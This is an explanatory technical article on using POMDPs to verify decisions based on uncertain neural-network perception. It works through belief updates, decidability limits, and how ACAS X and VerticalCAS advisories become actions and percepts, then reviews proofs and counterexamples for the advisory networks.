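# POMDP models for verifying decisions based on uncertain neural-network perception

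## What is the decision problem, and why is it written as a POMDP?

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that acts step by step without seeing the true state of the world. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, treated it as a problem of control theory. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought methods from operations research to artificial intelligence. Their example is a robot in an office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes turns too far and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner.

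An aircraft or a car that perceives through a neural network is in much the same position. The network turns a camera image into a label such as "left of the centreline". The label is sometimes wrong, and even a correct label is coarse. The control software still has to pick an action, and somebody has to argue that the action is safe.

### The loop, and where the network sits in it

Such a vehicle repeats one cycle: it senses, perceives, chooses and acts. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write the cycle as four equations. In slightly changed notation, with $s_t$ for the true state at time $t$, $x_t$ for the camera image, $o_t$ for the percept (the network's output, here a discrete label) and $a_t$ for the action:

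$$x_t = g(s_t, e_t), \qquad o_t = h(x_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).$$

The sensor is $g$, the network is $h$, the controller is $\pi$, and $f$ describes how the vehicle moves. All four functions are deterministic in this account. The only randomness comes from $e_t$, which stands for whatever else affects the image, such as light or weather, and is sampled anew at each step from an unknown distribution $E$.

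The network $h$ is usually a classifier, which computes a confidence for each possible class and outputs the class with the highest confidence as the percept. Many classifiers consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A ReLU classifier is therefore piecewise linear up to its final scores, and the inputs that receive a given label form regions with flat sides, which a program can compute exactly if the network is small. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, use a classifier with a single hidden layer of 14 ReLUs that maps a car's two coordinates to one of 16 grid cells. Networks that read camera images are far larger, and Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*,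 observe that verifying a network directly works only at modest sizes.

### MDP, POMDP and belief

Suppose first that the controller could see the state. The model would then be a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts:

- a set $S$ of states,
- a set $A$ of actions,
- transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$, the chance of moving to $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$,
- a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

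"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. In an MDP, the agent may be unsure what its actions will do, but it has what Kaelbling and colleagues call "complete and perfect perceptual abilities".

A POMDP takes these abilities away. It keeps the four parts and adds a set $O$ of percepts and an emission probability $Z(o \mid s)$, the chance that true state $s$ produces percept $o$. In terms of the loop above,

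$$Z(o \mid s) = \Pr_{e \sim E}\big[\,h(g(s,e)) = o\,\big],$$

so one number absorbs the sensor, the weather and the network together.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest policy for a POMDP uses only the latest percept, like the $\pi$ in the loop. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that this does badly because their robot would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Acting on the single most probable state is better but still not enough in general, because it ignores how uncertain the agent is about its state, and an agent that is lost may do best to look for a landmark. A good policy has to use the whole history of actions and percepts.

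That history grows without limit, and the standard way to compress it is the belief, a probability distribution $b$ over the states given everything so far. After action $a$ and percept $o$, Bayes' rule turns $b$ into

$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s')\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''} Z(o \mid s'')\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s'')\,b(s)}.$$

The inner sum gives the probability of each next state before the percept is taken into account. The factor $Z(o \mid s')$ then weights each state by the probability of the percept in that state, and the denominator rescales the results to sum to one. If the model is correct, the belief contains everything that past data could tell the agent about the present state, as Kaelbling and colleagues note. A policy can therefore map beliefs to actions, and the POMDP becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs. There are infinitely many beliefs, even when the original POMDP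 has only two states.

### A detector with two states

Take an aircraft that needs to know whether an intruder (the other aircraft in the encounter) is above or below it. Its detector reports "above" with probability 0.9 when that is true and with probability 0.2 when it is false. The intruder stays on its side for now, so the prediction step changes nothing, and the prior belief in "above" is 0.5. After one report of "above" the belief is

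$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.818,$$

and after a second, independent report it is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.818}{0.9 \times 0.818 + 0.2 \times 0.182} = 0.953.$$

Each report of "above" multiplies the odds by $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$, and each report of "below" divides them by $0.8/0.1 = 8$. If the second report had been "below", the belief would have dropped from 0.818 to 0.36. If the intruder has a one-in-ten chance of changing sides between the reports, the prediction step lowers the belief from 0.818 to 0.755 before the second report arrives, and a second report of "above" then raises it to 0.933.

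These figures depend on the assumed rates of 0.9 and 0.2. If the true rate of false "above" reports were 0.3, two reports would justify a belief of only 0.9. The aircraft's computer, still using 0.2, would calculate 0.953, and nothing in the Bayes update would reveal the mistake.

### Two sources of uncertainty

The detector is uncertain because one state can produce different percepts. When the intruder is above, the detector labels it "above" nine times out of ten and "below" the other time. With a camera, lighting can cause the difference. Watson and colleagues tested TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading relative to the runway centreline from camera images. It got the heading right on 91.25% of a set of bright images and 53.87% of a set of dark ones.

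An agent can be uncertain even when perception makes no errors, because one percept can cover many states. The parking network of Yan and colleagues always gives the same grid cell for the same car position, but the car still does not know where it is within the region that gives that cell. Kaelbling and colleagues give a small example in which this is the only problem with perception. Four squares lie in a row and the third is the goal. The agent always recognises the goal, but the other three squares look identical. A move east works with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and a wall stops any move off either end. The agent can sharpen its belief by moving and noting whether it sees the goal. If it starts with equal belief in squares 1, 2 and 4, moves east and does not see the goal, it should assign them probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing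 the goal, these become 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736.

A POMDP represents both sources in the observation function $Z$. If coverage is the only source, every $Z(o \mid s)$ is 0 or 1, but if the percept also varies within a state, some entries lie strictly between 0 and 1. This formal distinction can be removed by moving the randomness into the state. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (Bork, Katoen and Quatmann, 2022) notes that a POMDP with random observations has an equivalent with deterministic observations and a polynomially larger state space.

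Anyone with the weights of a small ReLU classifier can calculate exactly which inputs get which label. If those inputs are themselves the state, as in the parking example, this gives $Z$ without any testing. But nobody can calculate how a camera image of a runway changes with the weather, because that depends on $g$ and $E$, which have no exact formula. In such cases, researchers usually estimate $Z$ from labelled test images, by counting the network's outputs for each true state in a confusion matrix. Because the test set is finite, these counts only approximate $Z$ under the test conditions.

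The Bayes update in the detector example also assumes that percepts are independent given the state, but two images taken a second apart share the same light. Suppose the 0.9 and 0.2 are averages over two equally common conditions, with rates of 0.98 and 0.05 in bright light and 0.82 and 0.35 in the dark. Two reports of "above" under the same unknown light then justify a belief of 0.929, while the update that assumes independence gives 0.953. The chance of being wrong is therefore about 1.5 times what the aircraft's computer calculates. Making the light part of the hidden state can fix this, but only if somebody has thought of the light and has test data for each condition.

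### What counts as a good policy

Two objectives dominate this literature. One is expected discounted reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, R(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Kaelbling and colleagues offer a concrete reading: the sum equals the expected plain total if the run ends at each step with probability $1-\gamma$. The other objective is the probability of safety, the chance that the state stays inside a designated safe set $C$ for the next $N$ steps. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, work with sets from every state of which some policy keeps the system inside for $N$ steps with at least a stated probability. Watson and colleagues compute the complement, the probability of reaching an error state such as an excessive deviation from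 the centreline.

A designer can express safety through rewards, but a policy with a high value does not necessarily have a low probability of collision. If a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert a penalty of 1, the best policy will skip an alert whenever doing so raises the probability of collision by less than one in a thousand. Discounting also gives later collisions less weight, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a collision 50 steps away counts about half a percent as much as an immediate one.

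The usual reason for discounting, which Yan and colleagues give, is that undiscounted reward problems are undecidable even for POMDPs with finitely many states, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly. The difficulty is that a policy may keep benefiting from a longer history. Bork and colleagues show this with a three-state example in which two states look alike. One action gives an even chance of moving from the worse state to the better, and another collects a reward of 1, but only from the better state. Waiting $n$ steps before collecting yields an expected reward of $1-(1/2)^n$, so waiting one step longer is always better and no plan is optimal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same plans yield $0.9^n(1-(1/2)^n)$, which peaks at 0.638 when $n = 3$.

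The usual answer needs a correction, though. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, set out which questions an algorithm can settle. For the plain infinite total, whether the best expected value exceeds a given threshold is undecidable. With discounting, that question is *still* undecidable in its strict form. What discounting buys is approximation. Stopping the count after $N$ steps changes the return by at most

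$$\frac{\gamma^N \max|r|}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\max|r|$ is the largest possible one-step reward in absolute size, and problems with a finite number of steps are decidable. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between $-1$ and $1$, 66 steps suffice for an error below 0.01. (The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) lists near-optimal solutions under discounting as undecidable too. That is hard to square with this bound, at least if "near-optimal" means within a fixed distance of the best value.)

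Whether the probability of safety meets a given threshold is also undecidable when there is no time limit. The chance of ever reaching a bad state is an undiscounted total reward, with a reward of 1 on entry and 0 otherwise, as Bork and colleagues note for reachability in general. The threshold question remains undecidable even when policies are restricted to finite memory, according to *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013). A limit of $N$ steps makes it decidable, which is one good reason to state safety guarantees over a finite horizon. The finite-horizon problem is still hard, however. Latha and colleagues list the version for expected reward as PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

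### What "verification" refers to

Researchers use the word for jobs that prove rather different things.

Watson and colleagues, like Peper and colleagues, check a fixed controller. If the controller reacts only to the latest percept, the loop is a Markov chain, a model with states and transition probabilities but no actions to choose. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the sum of $Z(o \mid s)$ over all percepts $o$ that lead the controller to an action with result $s'$. Standard software then computes the probability of an error without tracking a belief. This calculation covers only one controller and does not establish whether a better one exists.

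Yan and colleagues compute a policy for a neuro-symbolic POMDP, which has continuous states and percepts that come from a trained classifier. Their algorithm computes lower and upper bounds on the best achievable value. The lower bound is a guarantee on the expected discounted reward, and the gap between the bounds is the most a better policy could add. Neither bound is a probability of safety, for the reasons above.

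Scarbro and Mangal leave the controller unchanged and add a shield after it, a filter that removes actions judged unsafe before the vehicle carries them out. The shield can protect a system with an unchecked controller, including a learned one, and the guarantee covers the actions the shield allows. The safety case also depends on the belief at every step. Suppose the shield permits a descent only if the probability that the intruder is above is at least 0.95. After two reports from the detector in the example, the shield allows the descent if the rate of false "above" reports is 0.2 and blocks it if the rate is 0.3.

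## What is an advisory, and how does a set of advisories become a set of actions?

An advisory is an instruction that a collision avoidance system gives a pilot, such as "climb" or "do not descend". It is meant to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 100 ft of each other vertically and 500 ft horizontally. In POMDPs for systems designed for real aircraft, the advisory is the action, but in the case study by Yan and colleagues it is the percept, and the action is the acceleration that the pilot picks after hearing it. Both models can use the same kind of neural network.

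### From TCAS to ACAS X

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) traces it to 1956, when John Morrel, a scientist at Bendix Aviation, published a paper on the idea a month before two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. Congress required the current type, TCAS II, only after a Piper Cherokee ran into an Aeromexico DC-9 over Cerritos, California, in 1986.

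TCAS II queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to project how soon and how closely they will pass. Fixed rules turn these projections into alerts. A traffic advisory only prompts the pilot to look for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory is a command to change or limit the vertical speed, and pilots have to follow it. The research models cover only resolution advisories and call them advisories. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units coordinate so that, for example, one crew climbs while the other descends. According to SKYbrary's *ACAS X* (2025), TCAS II reduces collision risk in Europe by a factor of about five or more.

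The rules also produce alerts when the aircraft would have passed safely, and this would happen more often if air traffic control spaced aircraft more closely. Since 2008 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Its designers specify a probabilistic model of how encounters develop and a penalty for each kind of bad outcome, instead of writing the alerting rules by hand. A computer then works out the best advisory for every situation in advance, using dynamic programming, which starts at the end of the encounter and works backwards. The aircraft carries the result as a large table of numbers.

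In MDP terms, a state describes the relative position and motion of the two aircraft, and an action is an advisory, including the option of no alert. The transition probabilities describe how both aircraft may move over the next second. The reward function gives a large penalty for an NMAC and smaller penalties for alerts. SKYbrary lists the alerts that the designers most wanted to avoid: reversals (a "climb" that turns into a "descend"), advisories that send the aircraft through the intruder's altitude, and disruptive advisories in non-critical encounters.

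This trade seems to have both improved safety and reduced alerts. FAA studies, as reported by SKYbrary, found that ACAS Xa, the variant for airliners, improved safety by 20% on a model of US encounters and cut alerts by 65% on recorded radar tracks. A European study found about 60% fewer resolution advisories and a safety gain of 16% to 24% when both pilots follow their advisories, or about 47% when one of them does not. These figures come from simulated encounters and replayed recordings, and the assumption about pilots changes the safety gain by a factor of about two to three.

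The sensors are noisy, so the aircraft never knows the state exactly. Accounts differ on what this makes of the model. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, describe ACAS Xa as an MDP, while Bianco, in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, calls it a POMDP. Both fit, because the computation has two stages. The table gives a score $Q(s,a)$ for each advisory $a$ in each state $s$, as if the state were visible. In flight, the aircraft's computer estimates a belief $b$ over the current positions and velocities and uses it to look up the table. A standard way to do this, called QMDP in the POMDP literature, is to average the scores and issue the advisory

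$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a).$$

Suppose the intruder is either above or below. If it is above, the table gives "descend" a score of −20, "climb" −900 and no alert −300. If it is below, the scores for "climb" and "descend" swap. After one report of "above" from the two-state detector, the belief in "above" was 0.818. Weighted by this belief, the average scores are −180 for "descend", −300 for no alert and −740 for "climb", so the pilot hears "descend". "Descend" stops being the best choice when the belief falls below 0.68. At 0.6, for example, it averages −372, so no alert is better.

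QMDP never values an action for the information it brings, because its scores assume that the state will be visible from the next second on. This probably matters little in collision avoidance, where new surveillance data arrive about every second regardless of which advisory is issued. It would matter more for the robot that is lost and needs to look for a landmark.

### Where ACAS X stands in 2026

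ACAS X is an approved standard, but airlines do not yet use it. The FAA's equipment standard for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020, and the agency stopped accepting new applications for TCAS II in March 2022. *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023) reports that the FAA had received no applications under the new standard by September 2023. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, has provisions for ACAS Xa that became applicable in November 2022. The European Union (2025) later changed its rules to accept ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS II version 7.1.

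In June 2026 AIN reported that ACAS Xa was approved in European airspace but not yet deployed there. US rules will require it only on aircraft with an entirely new type certificate, and Cam Morast, a product manager at the avionics maker ACSS, told AIN that he therefore expects it between 2035 and 2040. ACSS plans to certify ACAS Xu, the variant for uncrewed aircraft, in 2027. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Administrator Bedford Updates Senate Commerce on Post DCA-Crash Safety Improvements* reports that the FAA administrator told senators a mandate would take about a decade. A House bill would require the FAA to write such a mandate, according to the section summary that the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) released in March.

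Bianco claims the opposite, that ACAS X has been operational on commercial aircraft for years. This is hard to reconcile with the absence of any application by late 2023, or with a manufacturer's references to certifying ACAS Xa in the future. He seems to have mistaken regulatory approval for actual use.

### How VerticalCAS chooses an advisory

Researchers who want to test verification methods mostly work on simplified systems. VerticalCAS is an open-source one that Julian and colleagues built, loosely following an early prototype of ACAS Xa. They stress that it is not the system that will fly. Its state has five variables:

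- $h$, the altitude of the intruder relative to the ownship (the aircraft that carries the system), from −8,000 to 8,000 ft,
- $v_O$, the ownship's climb rate, from −100 to 100 ft/s,
- $v_I$, the intruder's climb rate, over the same range,
- $a_{\text{prev}}$, the previous advisory,
- $\tau$, the time in seconds until the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally.

The last variable compresses the whole horizontal geometry into one number. If $r$ is the horizontal distance, $r_p$ is 500 ft and $r_v$ is the closing speed, then

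$$\tau = \frac{r-r_p}{r_v}.$$

An intruder 10,500 ft away that closes at 500 ft/s gives $\tau = 20$ s. The state includes the previous advisory because it limits what the system may issue next. For example, VerticalCAS does not allow a strong climb or descent command straight after "clear of conflict" because it could confuse a pilot.

The next step is to compute the table of scores. The score of an advisory is its immediate reward plus the expected score of the best advisory one step later:

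$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The computer solves this on a grid of states. A real encounter usually falls between grid points, so the computer interpolates between their scores. Once the table is complete, VerticalCAS issues the advisory with the highest score. Unlike the run-time logic of ACAS X, it uses a single value for each state variable instead of a belief (a probability distribution over states).

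The highest-scoring advisory is not always sensible. Julian and colleagues found that when an NMAC is imminent and unavoidable, "clear of conflict" tends to score highest in the table, because the reward penalises alerts even when they cannot help. If the penalty is 1,000 for an NMAC and 1 for an alert, silence before a certain NMAC scores −1,000 and any alert scores −1,001. They fix this by reusing the advisory for $\tau = 6$ whenever $\tau$ is below six seconds.

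A fine grid takes a lot of memory, which avionics hardware may not have. With 40 values of $h$, 25 of each climb rate, 41 of $\tau$, nine previous advisories and nine scores per state, the table has 83 million entries. Julian and colleagues replaced their table with neural networks trained to reproduce its scores, using a loss function that also favors ranking the same advisory first. They trained nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Each takes the other four variables as inputs and outputs nine scores, and the system again issues the advisory with the highest score. With six hidden layers of 45 units, each network has 10,989 weights and biases, or about 99,000 across all nine. The compression is approximate, so a network can rank a different advisory first than the table does, including in states where this is dangerous.

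Yan and colleagues trained smaller networks of the same design. In their model the intruder always climbs at 30 ft/s, so each network needs only three inputs: relative altitude, the ownship's climb rate and time. Each network has one hidden layer of 16 ReLUs and 217 weights and biases in total. Their whole method depends on calculating exactly which states receive each advisory, and a program can do this for networks of this size.

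### Nine advisories, five sets of accelerations

The table below lists the nine advisories. The permitted climb rates and the minimum acceleration come from Julian and colleagues. The last column shows the accelerations that Yan and colleagues assign to each advisory. The symbol $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity.

| Advisory | Meaning | Permitted climb rate (ft/min) | Minimum acceleration | Accelerations in the POMDP (ft/s²) |
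|---|---|---|---|---|
| COC | Clear of conflict | any | none | −3, 0, +3 |
| DNC | Do not climb | 0 or less | $g/4$ | −9.33, −8.33, −7.33 |
| DND | Do not descend | 0 or more | $g/4$ | +7.33, +8.33, +9.33 |
| DES1500 | Descend at least 1,500 ft/min | −1,500 or less | $g/4$ | −9.33, −8.33, −7.33 |
| CL1500 | Climb at least 1,500 ft/min | +1,500 or more | $g/4$ | +7.33, +8.33, +9.33 |
| SDES1500 | Strengthen descent to at least 1,500 ft/min | −1,500 or less | $g/3$ | −11.7, −10.7, −9.7 |
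| SCL1500 | Strengthen climb to at least 1,500 ft/min | +1,500 or more | $g/3$ | +9.7, +10.7, +11.7 |
| SDES2500 | Strengthen descent to at least 2,500 ft/min | −2,500 or less | $g/3$ | −11.7, −10.7, −9.7 |
| SCL2500 | Strengthen climb to at least 2,500 ft/min | +2,500 or more | $g/3$ | +9.7, +10.7, +11.7 |

The last column contains only five different sets. "Clear of conflict" has its own set, and the other eight advisories share the remaining four, two advisories to a set. Each set contains three accelerations, and the resulting 15 accelerations are the actions of the POMDP.

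In the POMDP, "do not climb" and "descend at least 1,500 ft/min" therefore permit exactly the same accelerations. They are quite different in VerticalCAS, where a pilot in level flight already complies with "do not climb". In the POMDP, the same pilot must accelerate downwards to comply, and after three seconds at −8.33 ft/s² the aircraft is descending at 1,500 ft/min. If the advisory stays in force for another three seconds, the descent rate reaches 3,000 ft/min, the limit of the model's range.

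The difference comes from the two definitions of compliance. For Julian and colleagues, an aircraft complies if its climb rate is in the permitted range, or if it is accelerating towards that range with at least the minimum acceleration. For Yan and colleagues, an action complies with an advisory if it is one of the accelerations listed for that advisory, whatever the aircraft's climb rate. Neither definition implies the other. An aircraft already descending at 2,000 ft/min obeys "descend at least 1,500 ft/min" in VerticalCAS without accelerating, but in the POMDP an acceleration of 0 complies only with "clear of conflict". Conversely, an acceleration of −7.33 ft/s² complies in the POMDP, although its magnitude is below the minimum of $g/4$, about 8.04 ft/s².

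Starting from level flight, an aircraft that follows "climb at least 1,500 ft/min" by accelerating at $g/4$ and then holding that climb rate gains 100 ft in 5.6 s. One that keeps accelerating at 8.33 ft/s² takes 4.9 s. The 0.7 s difference is noticeable in an encounter that lasts at most 20 s, and it makes avoidance look slightly easier in the POMDP than under the original advisory.

Horizontal advisories translate into actions more directly. ACAS Xu can also command turns, and the simplified horizontal logic that researchers use as a benchmark has five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second. Each advisory specifies a different turn rate, so the five advisories become five actions. Yan and colleagues still chose the vertical problem because turning makes the motion nonlinear,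 which would bend the flat-sided regions of their networks into curved ones that their method cannot represent.

### The advisory changes from action to percept

The POMDP of Yan and colleagues shifts the decision from the avoidance system to the ownship:

| | ACAS X and VerticalCAS | POMDP of Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | the avoidance system | the ownship's pilot or autopilot |
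| Information for the decision | surveillance data, or in VerticalCAS the state itself | the advisory |
| Action | the advisory | an acceleration |
| Pilot's response | part of the transition model | what the policy chooses |
| Role of the neural networks | they store the policy | they produce the percept |

A policy for this POMDP takes the advisories as given and determines what the ownship does with them, rather than improving them. This is easy to miss because the networks and the names of the advisories stay the same.

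As a percept, an advisory gives limited information about the state. Every emission probability is 0 or 1, as with the parking network, but one advisory covers a whole region of states, and the region for "clear of conflict" can be large. With nine networks, the same state can also produce different advisories depending on the previous one, so the ownship has to remember the last advisory to interpret the new one.

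The pilot in this model resembles an autopilot with very poor instruments more than a person. A real pilot has a vertical speed indicator and a display of nearby traffic, which AIN describes as a set of coloured symbols. The modelled pilot sees neither and has to infer even the aircraft's own climb rate from an initial belief and the actions taken since. Yet this pilot knows exactly which states lead each network to each advisory, updates a belief over them every second and reacts without delay.

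### Three ways to define the action set

If advisories *bind*, the advisory is the action, and the model includes a fixed response to it. This is close to the official position. AIN notes that pilots have to follow resolution advisories, and the FAA lists a notice to operators titled "Fly the RA". Crews do not always comply. According to FlightGlobal, the pilots of a Japan Airlines 747 over Shizuoka 25 years ago initially obeyed air traffic control instead of their advisory and missed another jet by a few metres. The two aircraft carried 677 people. A similar conflict between a controller's instructions and an advisory led to the collision over Überlingen the following year.

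A model with binding advisories can include a probability that the pilot does not comply. Suppose the risk of an NMAC is 0.001 if the pilot complies and 0.3 if not. With 90% compliance, the overall risk is 0.0309, and nearly all of it comes from encounters in which the pilot does not comply. A guarantee that assumes full compliance would leave out those encounters.

If advisories are suggestions, every action is available after every percept. Yan and colleagues formally define their model this way, with all 15 accelerations available at all times, although their prose describes a narrower choice in which the ownship either uses one of the accelerations suggested for the current advisory or does not accelerate. They make all the accelerations available so that the ownship can deviate from the advisory when its belief gives it a reason to.

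The remaining option is to make actions *available only for certain percepts*. The general definition of their model allows this through a function that gives the available actions for each combination of memory and percept. The set of available actions must not depend on anything hidden, because the agent has to know what it can choose. VerticalCAS already has such a restriction, because the previous advisory limits the next one. Real systems also suppress resolution advisories near the ground. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac in Washington, killing 67 people. Neal Suchy, who manages the FAA's TCAS programme, told investigators that both TCAS and ACAS Xa would have given only a traffic alert at that height.

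The following example shows how this choice affects a guarantee. Both aircraft are climbing at 30 ft/s, the intruder is 50 ft above the ownship, and five seconds remain. In the case study, a collision occurs if the aircraft are within 100 ft vertically when one or zero seconds remain. The ownship therefore has four seconds to add more than 50 ft of vertical separation, and a constant downward acceleration of $a$ ft/s² adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times a \times 4^2 = 8a$ ft. Suppose the advisory is "descend at least 1,500 ft/min" throughout, and the ownship keeps the same acceleration.

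| Action set | Choices | Largest separation after 4 s | Does every choice avoid the collision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding, with a response of −8.33 ft/s² | 1 | 117 ft | yes |
| Only compliant accelerations available | 3 | 125 ft | yes |
| Compliant accelerations, or none | 4 | 125 ft | no |
| Suggestion, all accelerations available | 15 | 144 ft | no |

Adding actions never lowers the best achievable result, because the old choices are still available, but it can only make it harder for *every* choice to be safe. A larger action set therefore helps when the policy picks the action and hurts when the set represents what an unpredictable pilot might do. Julian and colleagues treat the permitted climb rates as what the pilot might do, and check the extreme trajectories of an aircraft that complies. Yan and colleagues let the policy pick, so their result describes the best the ownship can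 do with 15 accelerations and would not carry over to a pilot who has only three.

The size of the set also affects the computation. Over five seconds, 15 actions give 759,375 possible sequences, compared with 243 for three. Yan and colleagues solved the problem with both three and 15 actions.

Their reward does not penalize any acceleration, and compliance changes only a stored level of trust in the advisories. An optimal policy may therefore contradict an advisory even when a compliant action would be just as safe. Current rules require the crew to follow the advisory, so an airline could not use such a policy.

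## What can be proved about the advisories when the state is known exactly?

Before anyone put these advisories into a POMDP, researchers tried to prove them safe assuming the state is known exactly. No method can prove that an NMAC never happens, because two aircraft flying head-on at the same altitude may already be too close to avoid each other. A proof can only show that, from certain starting states, the advisories keep the aircraft apart, provided both fly as the model assumes.

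### Safe regions for ACAS X

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the ACAS X developers and examined the system's own score table (*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2015). They first calculated a safe region for each advisory, the set of intruder positions from which the advisory cannot lead to an NMAC if the pilot follows it.

Take "climb at least 1,500 ft/min", with its minimum acceleration $a = g/4$ and its target climb rate $v_{lo} = 25$ ft/s. From an initial climb rate $v_O$ below the target, an ownship whose pilot does only the minimum gains an altitude of

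$$h_n(t) = \begin{cases} v_O t + \tfrac{1}{2} a t^2 & \text{while } t < (v_{lo}-v_O)/a, \\ v_{lo}\,t - \dfrac{(v_{lo}-v_O)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards.} \end{cases}$$

A level intruder is in the safe region if this path clears it by more than 100 ft while the two aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally. Suppose the ownship starts in level flight and $\tau$ is 10 seconds. The ownship gains 211 ft in that time, so the advisory is safe for any intruder less than 111 ft above the ownship's starting altitude. Climbing harder only increases the separation.

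Jeannin and colleagues then used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions, to prove that no NMAC can occur however often the system changes its advisory, as long as each new advisory is safe when it is issued. They compared the safe regions with the ACAS X table at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points. With a pilot who takes three seconds to react, either the table's advisory was safe or no safe advisory existed at 97.7% of the points. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table gave an unsafe advisory although a safe one existed.

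The 97.7% includes both the points where the advisory works and those where nothing would, and it counts each point once, however rarely aircraft reach it. Including both kinds of points probably also explains why a pilot who reacts instantly produces slightly *more* counterexamples (2.4%), since a delay presumably turns some situations that an advisory could resolve into ones where nothing would work.

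In one counterexample, the ownship is climbing at 3,000 ft/min towards an intruder that is 1,200 ft higher, 4,000 ft away and descending at the same rate. Without an advisory, the two would reach the same altitude after 12 seconds, and the ownship would be over 700 ft above the intruder by the time they came within 500 ft horizontally. But the table advises "do not climb", so the ownship levels off and the intruder descends onto it about 20 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues traced the error mainly to the table's estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers then began improving.

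Not every counterexample is this serious, because the method rejects any advisory that doesn't stay safe forever, even if ACAS X could correct it later, as it often could. The comparison can also miss counterexamples because it covers only grid points. The system interpolates between these points, and the best advisory in the middle of a cell can differ from the best advisory at every corner.

### Safeable regions and the VerticalCAS networks

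Jeannin and colleagues dealt with later corrections in a longer 2016 article, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. Julian and colleagues built on that work when they checked the VerticalCAS networks. They call an advisory safeable if, after the pilot follows it for one second in the worst compliant way, the system can still prevent an NMAC with its strongest reversal or strengthening. If the system gives a safeable advisory whenever one exists, an intruder that starts in a safeable region never causes an NMAC. Checking every state separately would then be enough to prove the whole encounter safe.

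This check used Reluplex, a program that decides whether any input in a given region makes a ReLU network produce a given output. If Reluplex finds no such input, none exists. Fixing which ReLUs output zero makes the network linear, and Reluplex searches through the possible choices only as far as necessary.

Reluplex needs regions with flat sides, but safeable regions have curved boundaries that shift with the climb rate. Julian and colleagues therefore divided the ownship's climb rates into 100 ranges, replaced the curves with straight segments and cut the result into thin slices. They also had to assume that horizontal overlap never ends, because the networks receive $\tau$ but not the closing speed, and an intruder flying alongside at nearly the same speed may stay there.

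Of 42,032 queries, 3,957 (9.4%) produced a counterexample, a state in which the network gives an unsafeable advisory although a safeable one exists. This percentage is a poor guide to the share of real encounters affected. About two thirds of the counterexamples involved a "clear of conflict" advisory. Approximating the curves with straight segments does not seem to have caused the counterexamples. For the network used after "clear of conflict", Julian and colleagues repeated the check with finer and coarser segments, inside and outside the curves, and got 1,476 counterexamples every time.

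The criterion is part of the problem because the unsafeable regions for "climb" and "descend" can meet at a single point, and a network then passes only if it switches between the two advisories exactly there. A network that approximates a table will nearly always miss that point slightly. Julian and colleagues suggested checking only states with at least two safeable advisories, which would leave the network some room to switch.

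*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) later revisited the regions proved for ACAS X. It listed "do not climb" and "do not descend" as safe, but found a case in which the network followed "climb at least 1,500 ft/min" with a command to descend. Julian and colleagues had found counterexamples for both of the advisories it listed as safe, so the two studies must have used different networks or different safety conditions.

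### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Many checks on advisory networks cover only a single moment. For example, one early test on ACAS Xu networks confirmed that the network advises a strong right turn when the intruder approaches from the left. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) calls such properties sanity checks because they do not show what happens over the following seconds.

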